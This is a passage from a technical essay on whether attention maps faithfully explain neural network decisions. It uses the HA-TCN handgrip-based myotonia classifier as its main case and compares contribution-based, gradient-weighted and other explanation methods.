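Input gradients offer a simple repair. Let $g_{tj}$ be the size of the gradient of the activation at position $t$ with respect to reading $j$. Instead of adding 1 for every step in its field, each attended position can divide a total of 1 among them in proportion to their gradients:

$$R_j=\sum_{t\in RT}\frac{g_{tj}}{\sum_k g_{tk}}$$

Summing over all 750 positions, with each term multiplied by its attention weight $\alpha_t$, would also remove the arbitrary cut-off at the top tenth.

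The calculation would take very little compute for HA-TCN. Lin and colleagues describe only convolutions between the two layers. If there is nothing else between them, each second-layer activation is a fixed weighted sum of 148 readings, and anyone with the trained filters can calculate those weights once and use them for every recording. If there is a ReLU between the layers, the gradients vary with the recording and must be calculated separately for each one. Lin and colleagues did not report either version of the calculation, so we don't know where their highlights truly belong within the receptive fields.

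Gradients also have drawbacks. They measure sensitivity to a small change in each reading, so a filter with weights 1, 0 and −1 has a gradient of zero at the middle reading even though it responds to the slope across all three. Dividing each gradient by the total can make noise look like a clear pattern. One network in *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* appeared to have 99 per cent of its sensitivity near the predicted point, but only because its gradients were close to zero everywhere.

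### What tracing the field can rule out

A reading outside the theoretical field of an activation cannot have affected that activation, however the network was trained. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, used this fact to show that some explanations are false. They trained an image classifier whose later layers received only the top 5 of the 14 rows of its last convolutional activations. They traced the fields of those five rows back to the image and found that only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24 per cent of the image, lay outside them and so could not affect the output. A popular family of explanation methods still highlighted objects in those 54 rows. The maps were certainly wrong there, and this could be proved without judging what the classifier ought to use.

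Tracing cannot exclude any part of the recording from HA-TCN's decision, because a softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero and every reading lies in the receptive field of some activation. In the worked example, the 75 attended activations were computed only from steps 253 to 474. But the other 675 activations hold at least 55 per cent of the layer's attention weight, and their receptive fields cover the rest of the recording.

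The guarantee also does not apply to the highlight, which contains only about 75 of those 222 steps. The activation at position 474 depends on steps 327 to 474, and nearly half of these are outside the highlight. If that activation responded to a quirk at step 450, the map would not shade it.

If Lin and colleagues rescaled each recording separately, an attended position can also depend on force readings outside its 222 steps, because every input to the network depends on the highest and lowest force in the whole recording. Suppose a grip peaks at 200 newtons and returns to zero. A reading of 100 newtons during the release becomes 0.5. If a noise spike during the squeeze reaches 250 newtons, the same reading becomes 0.4, even if the spike is hundreds of steps outside the field.

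## What the handgrip maps showed, and whether looking right is evidence

Lin and colleagues compared the attention maps of HA-TCN with those of the two LSTMs that have attention. They averaged each network's maps separately for patients and healthy subjects. They also drew the maps for one recording from each group, with the top tenth of the time steps in red.

| Network | Average map, healthy subjects | Average map, patients | Red in the healthy example | Red in the patient example |
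|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | peak near step 310 | peak near step 400 | falling force, and the start of the curve | end of the relaxation phase |
| Bidirectional LSTM with attention | peak near step 300 | flatter, with large weights around step 200 | the squeeze | the squeeze |
| HA-TCN | peak near step 350 | peak near step 350 | falling force | falling force |

Over all subjects together, the bidirectional LSTM gave the most weight to steps 200 to 300. Lin and colleagues concluded from these inconsistencies that the LSTMs "cannot be used for interpretable diagnosis". They recommended HA-TCN because it highlights the phase that clinicians already use to make the diagnosis. (Their abstract adds that HA-TCN is more robust to noise than the attention LSTMs, but they report no experiment on noise.)

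The LSTM and HA-TCN curves are not quite comparable, because the LSTM curves show attention weights and the HA-TCN curves show the frequency count. The count spreads each attended position over its whole receptive field, which makes any two maps look more alike. If HA-TCN attended to second-layer positions 400 to 474 in patients and 475 to 549 in healthy subjects, the groups would share no attended positions, but their count curves would still overlap by 49 per cent. The peaks would be 75 steps apart, however, so this smoothing cannot be the only reason that HA-TCN's two peaks coincide.

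Averaging can also hide variation between recordings. Both group averages could peak near step 350 even if the maps of single recordings peaked anywhere between steps 200 and 500, and two examples out of 737 recordings are too few to rule this out. Lin and colleagues already had a rule for finding the start of the relaxation phase in each recording, so they could have reported how many of the 737 highlights came after it.

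### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's *plausibility*, or how convincing it is to humans, from its *faithfulness*, or how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. A program that has learned to imitate human explanations will produce plausible ones even if they have nothing to do with how the model decides. If a network diagnosed myotonia from a quirk of the sensor, a map that highlighted the quirk would be faithful but would look wrong to doctors.

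Researchers easily confuse looking right with being faithful. Tutek and Šnajder write that a faithful measure of importance should represent the true reasoning behind a decision, but they define a faithful attention distribution as one that puts most of its weight on the words a human reader would judge relevant. Under that definition, an accurate map of a network that relied on sensor noise could never count as faithful.

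Lin and colleagues' argument for HA-TCN can be set out in four steps:

1. Myotonia delays relaxation, so the relaxation phase contains the most useful information for the diagnosis.
2. The size of an attention weight is proportional to the relevance of its segment to the decision.
3. HA-TCN's map highlights the relaxation phase in patients and healthy subjects alike, and the LSTMs' maps do not.
4. Therefore HA-TCN diagnoses from the relaxation phase, as doctors do, and is the only one of the three that is usable for interpretable diagnosis.

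The first step is well supported. Moxley and colleagues measured the delay directly, and *Muscle Ultrasound Shear Wave Elastography as a Non-Invasive Biomarker in Myotonia* notes that clinical studies have used grip relaxation time as an endpoint. The third step is a fair observation if the averages are typical of single recordings. Together, these two steps establish that the relaxation phase is informative about the disease and that the map highlights it, but not that the network uses it. That conclusion depends on the second step, which Lin and colleagues do not test.

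Other work on movement data makes the same assumption. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Recognition of Fine-Grained Walking Patterns Using a Smartwatch*, trained recurrent networks with attention to distinguish 18 ways of walking, such as walking on snow or while holding an umbrella. They describe the attention weights as showing how much the result depends on the signal at different time steps. Nobody has a clinical criterion for where in a two-second arm swing the effect of the umbrella should appear, so readers cannot judge whether those maps look right. The handgrip case is unusually favourable because readers can make that judgement.

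### What the LSTMs' maps could mean

If attention weights do show relevance, the bidirectional LSTM's map is a successful explanation. A doctor can learn from it that the network relies on the squeeze, which is the kind of warning Lin and colleagues wanted explanations to give. The problem would then be the cue the network uses, not the map. If attention weights do not show relevance in an LSTM, we need a separate reason to think that they do in HA-TCN. Lin and colleagues point to HA-TCN's known receptive fields, but knowing an activation's receptive field does not show whether the activation mattered to the decision.

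The LSTMs may have found cues outside the relaxation phase. Sipos and colleagues estimate that patients' grip is about 24.6 kilograms weaker than healthy people's in the dominant hand and 22.5 kilograms weaker in the other. Rescaling each recording would hide this weakness but magnify the noise in a weak grip. A sensor error of 0.1 kilograms is 0.25 per cent of a 40-kilogram grip but 1 per cent of a 10-kilogram grip, so the hold would look rougher in a weaker grip. Lin and colleagues also mention that severe myotonia can make the signal noisy.

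A later myotonia detector also used measurements from outside the release. Cesarini, Costantini and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Detection of Myotonia using a Sensory Glove with Resistive Flex Sensors*, recorded 27 patients and 17 healthy people as they made a fist for at least five seconds and then opened the hand as fast as they could. Some of their features describe the opening, and others describe how much the signal wobbles around a straight line while the hand is closed or at rest afterwards. They note that some patients may have trouble keeping the hand open at rest. Their best classifier, which used 28 of the 232 features, was 91.1 per cent accurate. The design allowed for the possibility that the closed hand alone reveals the disease, but this result does not prove that it does.

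The LSTMs might equally have used the relaxation phase, even though their maps highlighted other parts of the signal. In the bidirectional version, a state during the squeeze can already contain information about the release, so a large weight on that state could let the release influence the decision. We cannot tell from Lin and colleagues' data whether the models relied on the squeeze or the release, since both are compatible with the same map and an accuracy of about 94 per cent. Finding out would require an intervention, such as replacing a patient's squeeze with a healthy person's and checking whether the output changes.

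The one-directional LSTM's map is arguably the most plausible of the three. In the patient example, it highlights the end of the relaxation phase, which is where Moxley and colleagues' measurements show the largest difference between a slow hand and a healthy one. This is also the first point at which a forward-reading network has processed the whole release. Lin and colleagues object that highlighting the end of the phase is inconsistent with the definition of myotonia. A doctor who knew Moxley's results might well prefer this map to HA-TCN's, so whether a map looks right depends on which expert is judging it.

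### How much a plausible map is worth

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in testing whether an explanation is faithful, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need an explanation. They also warn against trusting a model just because its designers call it inherently interpretable, a warning they apply to attention in particular.

This seems right as a rule for designing tests, but it may be too strict as a rule about evidence. Nothing in HA-TCN's training marked the relaxation phase as the place where myotonia shows, so the highlight could have landed on the squeeze, the hold or the flat stretch at the end. When it lands on the relaxation phase, that is some evidence that the network found the same information doctors know to be there.

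A map that highlights the relaxation phase is stronger evidence that the network uses that phase if the highlight would rarely land there otherwise. As an illustration, suppose the network is equally likely to use the phase or not. If a network that uses it has an 80 per cent chance of producing such a map, and one that does not has a 25 per cent chance, seeing the map raises the probability that the network uses the phase from 50 to 76 per cent. If the 25 per cent chance were 50 per cent instead, the probability would rise only to 62 per cent.

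The chance of an accidental match is probably high. If HA-TCN has only convolutions between the input and the attention scores, each second-layer score is the tanh of a weighted sum of the latest 148 readings. Before training, the weights are random, some positive and some negative. During a steady hold, they all multiply the same force, so the terms partly cancel. While the force is rising or falling, some weights multiply high readings and others low ones, so at some moments the terms cancel less, and the largest sums tend to occur then. In an idealised recording, where force jumps up and later drops straight back, the highest score almost always occurs when one of the two jumps is inside the 148-step window, and that jump is as likely to be the release as the squeeze. An untrained network could therefore put its peak attention at or just after the release about half the time, without having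 learned anything about myotonia.

Comparing the trained maps with those of untrained copies would show how much of the match came from training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) credits Adebayo and colleagues with the principle: if an explanation stays the same when someone randomises the model's weights, it explains nothing about the model. Another useful comparison would be with a fixed red band painted over steps 310 to 385 of every recording. All the subjects squeezed, held and released in the same order, so this band might fall on the relaxation phase in most recordings, and it would be perfectly consistent between patients and healthy people. Lin and colleagues reported neither comparison.

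Choosing among networks by their maps weakens the evidence further. If three networks each have an independent 25 per cent chance of matching by accident, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one will. Lin and colleagues recommended HA-TCN over equally accurate LSTMs because its map agreed with clinical practice. Developers who select models this way will get convincing maps whether or not the maps are faithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that plausibility is best seen as an incentive of whoever gives the explanation, and that pursuing it is an ethical issue.

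Another, probably better, argument that HA-TCN uses the relaxation phase does not involve attention. The phase is the most informative part of the recording that doctors know of, training pushes a network to use whatever is informative, and HA-TCN is right about 94 per cent of the time. But the same argument applies to the LSTMs, which are about as accurate. If all three networks use the relaxation phase, the bidirectional LSTM's map was badly misleading about it, and attention maps are not reliable enough to support the argument based on HA-TCN's map.

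Nobody appears to have published a test of the handgrip maps since 2019. Cesarini and colleagues cite HA-TCN as one of the few earlier attempts to detect myotonia with AI, but they built a different kind of detector. Lin and colleagues left the comparison with non-attention explanation methods to future work.

### A stable map that did not track the decision

Lin and colleagues stress that HA-TCN's maps are consistent, highlighting the same phase in everyone. But a map can be very consistent without reflecting what the model depends on. Won (2026), in *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, measured these two properties separately in a network that detects attempts to fool voice-based identity checks with synthetic speech or replayed recordings of the real speaker.

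The network combines a large pretrained speech model with 152 hand-designed acoustic measurements, such as the irregularity of vocal-fold vibrations. It sorts the measurements into six groups and assigns each group attention weights over 13 layers of the speech model, which gives a map of six rows and 13 columns. Because the attention is over layers rather than time steps, its closest counterpart in HA-TCN is the choice between that network's two layers. Won's question still applies, since it applies to any attention map.

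To measure stability, Won drew 200 random resamples of the test recordings and recalculated the average map for each. The maps had an average rank correlation of 0.993 with one another (1 would mean identical ordering), and the cell with the most attention was the same in all 200. To measure faithfulness, Won set one layer at a time to zero in the attention calculation, left the rest of the network unchanged, and recorded how much the error rate rose. If the map is faithful, zeroing the layers with the most attention should raise the error rate the most.

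This was roughly what happened for replayed speech, where the rank correlation between attention and damage was 0.62 (*p* = 0.03). For synthetic speech the correlation was −0.28 (*p* = 0.35), so there was no sign that attention tracked importance. Both figures are imprecise because they come from only 13 layers. By a standard approximation, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9 for replayed speech and from −0.7 to 0.3 for synthetic speech. Neighbouring layers also carry overlapping information, so removing one may understate its importance. Won accepts that the method may not have been sensitive enough to detect a real relationship for synthetic speech.

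A second experiment makes the negative result more convincing. Won set the output of the attention step to zero, so that the network classified speech using only a plain average of the speech model's layers. For replayed speech the error rate rose from 2.00 to 2.76 per cent, so the attention step was helping there. For synthetic speech it fell from 2.19 to 1.52 per cent, so the network did better without that output, even though the attention map was sharp and almost perfectly reproducible.

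Won explains this by distinguishing routing from contribution. Attention weights determine how the network mixes information, but later layers determine how much the mixture affects the output. The mixing can therefore follow the same pattern every time even if it has little effect on the output.

The stability figure is also less impressive than it looks, because resampling barely changes an average over thousands of recordings. The same caution applies to the smooth group curves from the handgrip study, which average over hundreds of recordings. A single network's attention was faithful for one kind of attack but apparently not for the other, so we can't tell from HA-TCN's design whether its maps are faithful. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which can vary between tasks and kinds of input.

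### What doctors do with explanations of a bad model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether hospital clinicians in the United States would catch a misleading model by looking at its explanations. The participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 without. The explanations were heat maps over the chest X-ray.

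The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the clinicians were right about 73 per cent of the time without AI. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when heat maps were included. The researchers also showed them predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heat maps did not help the clinicians recover, even when the maps highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density.

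In that study, the biased models' maps were implausible, but this visible warning did not help the clinicians. A plausible but unfaithful handgrip map would be harder to catch because it would have no such warning.

Clinicians gained an extra 1.5 points from heat maps of the accurate model, but this does not show that those maps were faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary text classifier whose explanations highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with these explanations because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation. But every explanation would be false, since the highlighted text had nothing to do with the decision.

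Even the gain in accuracy may not be typical. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7 per cent) as at low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a map of the pixels to which the prediction was most sensitive. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the prediction and to 88.5 per cent with the map, but the second gain was not statistically significant.

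### One map for two diagnoses

A doctor using HA-TCN would usually have a single recording and want to know why the network returned "patient". The average curves for patients and healthy subjects are nearly identical. If single recordings resemble these averages, the highlight looks much the same for either diagnosis, and nobody could tell the diagnosis from the highlight's position alone.

Jacovi and Goldberg say that many tests of faithfulness assume a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. They infer that different decisions should have different explanations. Read strictly, this would count against HA-TCN's maps, but that is probably unfair because the maps show only location. A doctor times the release in every subject, so "I timed the release" accurately describes the procedure whether or not the hand is healthy. It doesn't explain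 the diagnosis, which depends on how long the release took.

A faithful map of this kind would still have uses. It would support the general claim that the network uses the release and not the squeeze, which a hospital might want to know before adopting the network. It could also flag unusual recordings. If the highlight normally falls near step 350 but falls near step 600 in one recording, somebody should check that recording for a fault.

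The close alignment of the curves is also puzzling. If HA-TCN attended to the slow last part of the return to baseline, its peak should come later in patients, whose force takes longer to fall. The one-directional LSTM's peak does come later in patients, at about 400 compared with about 310 in healthy subjects. HA-TCN's peaks coincide, which would make more sense if it attended to the start of the release, since everyone is told to let go at about the same point. Yet Moxley and colleagues found little delay in that early part of the fall. Attention there could still help the network if the activations at those positions differ between the groups. And if the weights are so similar in patients and healthy people, most of the difference between the two diagnoses must come from the activations, which the map does not show.

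## Why a large weight need not mean a large contribution

A position's contribution to the decision depends on its activation as well as its attention weight, so a position with a large weight can still contribute little.

### Weight times score

Suppose a network averages its activations into a context vector $c$, and a final linear layer turns $c$ into a score for "patient". The layer multiplies $c$ by a vector of trained numbers $u$ and adds a constant $b$. Writing out the average gives

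$$\text{score}=u^{\top}c+b=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t\,(u^{\top}h_t)+b.$$

The *class score* of position $t$, $u^{\top}h_t$, is the score that position would produce, apart from $b$, if it had all the attention. The *contribution* of position $t$ is its attention weight times its class score, $\alpha_t\,(u^{\top}h_t)$, and the contributions add up exactly to the total score, apart from $b$.

| Position | Attention weight | Class score | Contribution |
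|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold | 0.3 | +2 | +0.6 |
| Release | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 |

With $b=0$ and the score for "healthy" fixed at 0, the total of 0.4 gives a probability of 0.60 that the subject is a patient. An attention map would highlight the squeeze, which contributed nothing to this total. The hold made the total positive, and the release reduced it.

It can be useful for a network to give half its attention to a position that contributes nothing, because attention weights must sum to one and attention to a neutral position therefore reduces the influence of all the others. Training rewards correct outputs, and a small contribution has the same effect on the output whether it comes from a small weight or a small class score.

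Whether the squeeze "contributes nothing" depends on where we put the zero of the class scores. If we add 1 to every class score and subtract 1 from $b$, every output stays the same, because the weights sum to one. But the contributions become 0.5, 0.9 and 0, and the squeeze now seems to support the diagnosis. We can avoid this ambiguity by calculating how the total would change if the network slightly raised one position's attention score before the softmax. The change per unit of attention score is the position's weight times the gap between its class score and the weighted average of all the class scores, here 0.4. This gives −0.2 for the squeeze, +0.48 for the hold and −0.28 for the release. More attention to the squeeze would lower the patient score by taking weight from the hold. Neither measure ranks the positions in the same order as the attention weights.

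This matters a lot for HA-TCN because the largest weight in a layer is at most 7.4 times the smallest, while the class scores have no such limit. A step with the smallest weight and a class score of 8 contributes more than a step with the largest weight and a class score of 1. The steps with the top tenth of weights could therefore exclude most of the steps that contribute most.

Training other networks has shown that attended items need not be useful. *Warranted Attention* (Yu and Ha, 2026) multiplies each attention-weighted item by a trained gate between 0.05 and 1 before adding the items up. When the task was to find passages that support the answer to a question, the gate averaged 0.89 for supporting passages and 0.51 for hard distractors, so the network had learned to cut the distractors' contributions roughly in half after attention was applied. The ranking score rose only slightly,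 from 0.911 to 0.914.

### The missing sign

Attention weights are never negative, so a doctor cannot tell from a highlight over the release whether the release raised or lowered the patient score. The frequency count that Lin and colleagues use has the same limitation, since it is only the number of attended positions that could have used each reading.

The problem is worst when the diagnosis is wrong. Suppose a healthy person with an unsteady grip lets go quickly. The rough hold contributes +2.0 and the quick release −1.6, so the network returns "patient" with a probability of 0.60. If the release has the larger attention weights, the map highlights it. The doctor concludes that the network detected slow relaxation, although the release was the best evidence that the hand was healthy.

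With more than two classes, each step needs a separate score for each class. In an example from Early and colleagues, a network identifies household appliances from recordings of their electricity use. One washing-machine recording contains short spikes, which the network associates with tumble dryers. Their signed map marks the spikes as evidence against "washing machine", whereas an attention map could only have marked them as more or less important.

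Early and colleagues' network uses *conjunctive pooling*, which scores every time step for every class, multiplies the scores by the step's attention weight, and averages the products. They compared four pooling methods on 85 public datasets, and conjunctive pooling gave the best explanations, as judged by removing the highest-ranked steps. Plain attention weights did poorly, which they attribute to the lack of class information. But if the classifier is linear, as Rehman and Mondal write it, conjunctive pooling and ordinary attention pooling compute the same thing apart from the constant term. Much of the advantage therefore probably comes from displaying weight times score instead of weight alone, although the networks were also trained separately.

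Rehman and Mondal's own version gives each step a different attention weight for each class and averages only the largest products. Keeping the top tenth raised the map's ranking accuracy on the web-traffic data from 0.722 to 0.755, with one training run per setting. But this removes almost all the evidence against a class from its score, so a class can lose only when another has stronger support.

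### What the ReLU steps add

HA-TCN is not quite a linear read-out, because it applies a ReLU to each layer's pooled vector. Lin and colleagues do not describe the final layer in detail, but suppose it is linear apart from the last step that turns the score into a probability. Let $a_i$ be the attention weight of layer $i$, and $u_k$ the final layer's weight for filter $k$. The contribution of position $t$ in layer $i$ is then

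$$a_i\,\alpha_{i,t}\sum_{k\,\in\,\mathrm{on}(i)}u_k\,h_{i,k,t},$$

where $\mathrm{on}(i)$ is the set of filters whose average over the whole recording is positive. The ReLU sets the others to zero. These contributions still add up to the total score, apart from the constant, but they are harder to interpret because all 750 positions together determine which filters are on.

A filter might have weighted activations of +0.3 in the release and −0.4 in the hold. Their sum is −0.1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so both positions get a contribution of zero. Without the hold, the filter would have passed on 0.3, so the hold cancelled the effect of the release, but the contributions don't show this.

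Credit can also be too large. If the weighted activations are 0.2 in the release, 0.2 in the flat stretch afterwards and −0.3 in the hold, the filter outputs their sum, 0.1. The release gets credit for 0.2, but removing it would lower the output by only 0.1, because the sum would become −0.1 and the ReLU would set it to zero. More generally, Yu and Ha point out that a split into separate items is preserved through a linear layer but does not directly carry over to a nonlinear one.

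This assumes that activations can be negative before pooling. If a ReLU followed each convolution, the pooled averages could never be negative and the later ReLU would do nothing. Lin and colleagues describe only convolutions before pooling, so the complication probably applies to their model.

### RETAIN, a network built to be taken apart

*RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) describes a network for health records. Anyone can calculate each input's contribution to the network's prediction from the weights and input values. The network takes a patient's sequence of visits, each with a list of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. For visit $j$, the input $x_{j,k}$ is 1 if code $k$ appears and 0 if it doesn't.

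RETAIN first adds up one trained vector per code to get a vector $v_j$ for the visit. Two recurrent networks then read the visits from the latest back to the earliest. One produces an ordinary attention weight $\alpha_j$ for each visit. The other produces a vector $\beta_j$ of numbers between −1 and 1, which rescale the separate entries of $v_j$ and can reverse their signs. The context vector is

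$$c=\sum_j\alpha_j\,(\beta_j\odot v_j),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. A linear layer with weights $W$ computes the prediction from $c$. If $m_k$ is the trained vector for code $k$, the contribution of that code at visit $j$ is

$$\omega_{j,k}=\alpha_j\,W(\beta_j\odot m_k)\,x_{j,k}.$$

An ordinary attention LSTM mixes information between time steps before averaging, so its activations are hard to trace to individual time steps. RETAIN moves the mixing into the calculation of the weights and keeps the path from each medical code to the prediction linear. Choi and colleagues observe that the visit weight $\alpha_j$ by itself shows which visit was influential but "not why".

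The researchers trained RETAIN to predict heart failure from 18 months of records, using 3,884 patients with the diagnosis and 28,903 without. It was as accurate as an ordinary recurrent network, each having an area under the ROC curve of 0.871 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). For one patient, old skin complaints contributed little to the prediction and recent heart problems contributed a lot. When the researchers added two drugs that treat irregular heart rhythm to this patient's record, the predicted risk fell from 24.7 to 21.7 per cent. The drugs had negative contributions, which showed that they lowered the predicted risk, and an attention weight could not have shown this.

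The same example shows the formula's main weakness, which is that it holds $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed even though both depend on the codes. Adding the drugs also shrank the contributions of heart valve disease and irregular rhythm at the last visit. The drugs caused this change, but the formula counts it under the diagnoses. So $\omega$ describes how the network computed its score, not how the score would change if a code were missing.

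Handgrip data would pose a further problem for RETAIN because each contribution is proportional to the input, so a force reading of zero contributes nothing. A hand that has already returned to baseline is strong evidence against myotonia, but the readings that show this would contribute nothing. Readings near the end of a slow release would contribute little, even though patients differ most from healthy people there. RETAIN is therefore better suited to records in which a 1 marks an event than to signals in which a low value can be evidence.

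### Multiplying attention by the gradient

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, proposed a correction for networks that already exist. Transformers stack many layers of attention, and each layer has several attention units, called heads, working in parallel. For each head, they take the matrix of attention weights $A$ and the gradient of the class score $y$ with respect to those weights. They then compute

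$$\bar A=\operatorname{mean}_{\text{heads}}\left[\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A}\odot A\right)^{+}\right],$$

where the plus sign means that negative entries become zero. Heads whose weights affect the class score more therefore count for more in the average.

With a linear read-out, the gradient for position $t$ equals its class score, so weight times gradient is exactly its contribution. In the three-position example, the products are 0, 0.6 and −0.2. Setting negative values to zero leaves 0, 0.6 and 0. The map is therefore specific to a class but does not show evidence against that class. To find the release, one would have to make a second map from the negative of the patient score, which gives 0, 0 and 0.2.

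In a deep transformer, a position in a late layer already contains information from other positions. Chefer and colleagues track this with a relevance matrix $R$, which starts as the identity (each position relevant only to itself), and update it at every layer:

$$R\leftarrow R+\bar A R$$

If position 2 draws on position 1 with strength 0.4 in the first layer, and position 3 draws on position 2 with strength 0.5 in the second, the update gives position 1 a relevance of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to position 3. Keeping the old $R$ in the sum accounts for the transformer's residual connections. The final map is the row of $R$ for the position that the network classifies from.

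Chefer and colleagues tested an image transformer by removing image patches from the most to the least relevant and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. A lower area means the important patches were removed first. Their method scored 17.3, and the raw attention of the last layer scored 24.0. Researchers have since applied gradient-weighted attention to clinical time series too. In such deep networks, weight times gradient only approximates a contribution, because the gradient describes the effect of small changes and can be quite different after a large one.

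### Testing whether the sign is right

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, checked whether explanations get the direction of an effect right. Their test removes the input with the largest explanation value, ignoring sign. The network's confidence in its prediction should then fall if the value was positive and rise if it was negative, and any other result counts as a violation. They averaged the results over three ways of removing an input: deleting it, replacing it with a blank, or setting its attention weight to zero.

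They also compared three versions of the correction, which multiply attention by the gradient, by only the gradient's sign, or by only its size. The table shows the percentage of violations on restaurant and business reviews (Yelp), news articles (AG News) and questions about images (VQA 2.0).

| Explanation | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight alone | 31 | 28 | 40 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16 | 18 | 27 |
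| Weight × size of gradient | 15 | 7 | 25 |
| Weight × gradient | 2 | 3 | 6 |

In nearly a third of the reviews, the word with the most attention lowered the network's confidence in its answer. Liu and colleagues stress the importance of the sign, but multiplying by size alone, which cannot produce a negative value, helped at least as much. It must have helped by picking a different top word that did support the prediction. Raw attention therefore often ranks the wrong input first, and it cannot mark an input as opposing the decision.

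The gains were smaller in transformers. Averaged over datasets, raw attention had violations in 45 per cent of cases, compared with 47 per cent for random weights. Multiplying the last layer's attention by its gradient reduced this to 29 per cent, and Chefer and colleagues' method of combining layers reduced it to 21 per cent. In simpler attention networks, raw attention had violations in 31 per cent of cases, and multiplying by the gradient reduced this to 7 per cent. Adding layers to these networks increased violations for almost every method. HA-TCN has only two convolutional layers, so it is probably closer to the simpler group, which included convolutional networks with attention on top.

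The test is partly circular. In a network with a linear read-out, setting a position's attention weight to zero removes exactly its weight times its class score, so weight times gradient necessarily gets the sign right for that kind of removal. The other two kinds of removal are more independent, but they can create inputs unlike anything in training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

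### Scaling attention to the task

Another approach is to change the network so that its attention explains more. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, gave every word in the vocabulary an additional score $s$ that does not depend on context. The context vector becomes

$$c=\sum_t\alpha_t\,s_{x_t}h_t,$$

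where $x_t$ is the word at position $t$. The network learns these scores during training. In the simplest version, it multiplies the word's input vector by one trained number and adds up the entries. The idea is that the score $s$, unlike a hidden state, belongs to that word alone.

The results for raw attention were mixed. With one common type of attention, removing the most attended word changed the decision in 5.4 per cent of texts without the scaling and 4.3 per cent with its simplest version. When Chrysostomou and Aletras ranked words by weight times gradient instead, the scaling raised the figure from 8.2 to 11.8 per cent. This makes sense because a word's contribution is now $\alpha_t\,s_{x_t}$ times its class score, and the gradient includes the scaling factor $s_{x_t}$, which is missing from the attention weight.

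It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from a better explanation. When words were again ranked by weight times gradient, the share that had to be removed before the decision changed fell from 41 to 21 per cent. But scaling changes the network, which may now rely on fewer words, and then removing words in any reasonable order would change its decision sooner. Methods that do not use attention also needed fewer removals on the scaled networks in most cases, which supports this reading.

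The method does not transfer easily to grip force, which has no vocabulary. The closest equivalent would be one score for each level of force, but a reading of 0.5 means something different when force is rising than when it is falling.

### A signed handgrip map without retraining

Lin and colleagues would have to train a new model to use RETAIN, conjunctive pooling, trained gates or task-specific scaling, because all of these change what the network computes. They could calculate the contributions in HA-TCN itself from the trained parameters and the recordings they already have. For each recording, they would run the network once, note which filters are on, and apply the formula for positions and layers.

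Multiplying the attention weights by their gradients would give the same numbers if the two layer weights are held fixed. Otherwise the gradient also includes each position's effect on the layer weights. Chefer and colleagues' rule for combining layers is unnecessary here, because HA-TCN passes information between its layers by convolution and uses attention only to pool it. If there are only convolutions between the force readings and the activations, each position's contribution can also be divided exactly among the readings that produced it, apart from a constant, although readings of zero would again be assigned no contribution. The sign test needs no retraining.

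The resulting map would use one colour for parts of the curve that raised the patient score and another for parts that lowered it. It could also explain why the two average curves peak at the same place. If HA-TCN does diagnose from the release, contributions near step 350 should tend to be higher in patients than in healthy people, even though the attention weights there are almost the same.

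## Whether different weights would have given the same decision

Even a map of contributions is calculated with the attention weights fixed. If very different weights would have produced the same diagnosis, it is less clear that the actual ones explain it. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, built the best-known case against attention maps partly on this point. They assume that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each input mattered (the agreement premise), and different weights should lead to a different prediction (the change premise). They found that trained networks often violate both expectations, and concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations.

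All their data were text rather than signals. The two medical datasets consisted of hospital discharge summaries of roughly 2,000 words each.

### Three experiments on text

Jain and Wallace's main network was a bidirectional LSTM with attention, similar to one that Lin and colleagues tried on the handgrip data. They compared the attention weights with two other measures of each word's importance. The first was the gradient of the output with respect to the word, with the attention weights held fixed. The second, called leave-one-out, was the change in output after deleting the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders.

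Attention agreed only weakly with the gradients. The mean τ was 0.08 and 0.13 for the two classes of 20 Newsgroups (posts about baseball or hockey), and 0.37 for film reviews from IMDb. On the diabetes task (whether a discharge summary had the billing code for diabetes), it was 0.38 for positive cases and 0.47 for negative ones. A τ of 0.47 means the rankings agree on just under three quarters of all pairs, and a τ of 0.08 means 54 per cent, hardly better than chance. Leave-one-out gave similar results.

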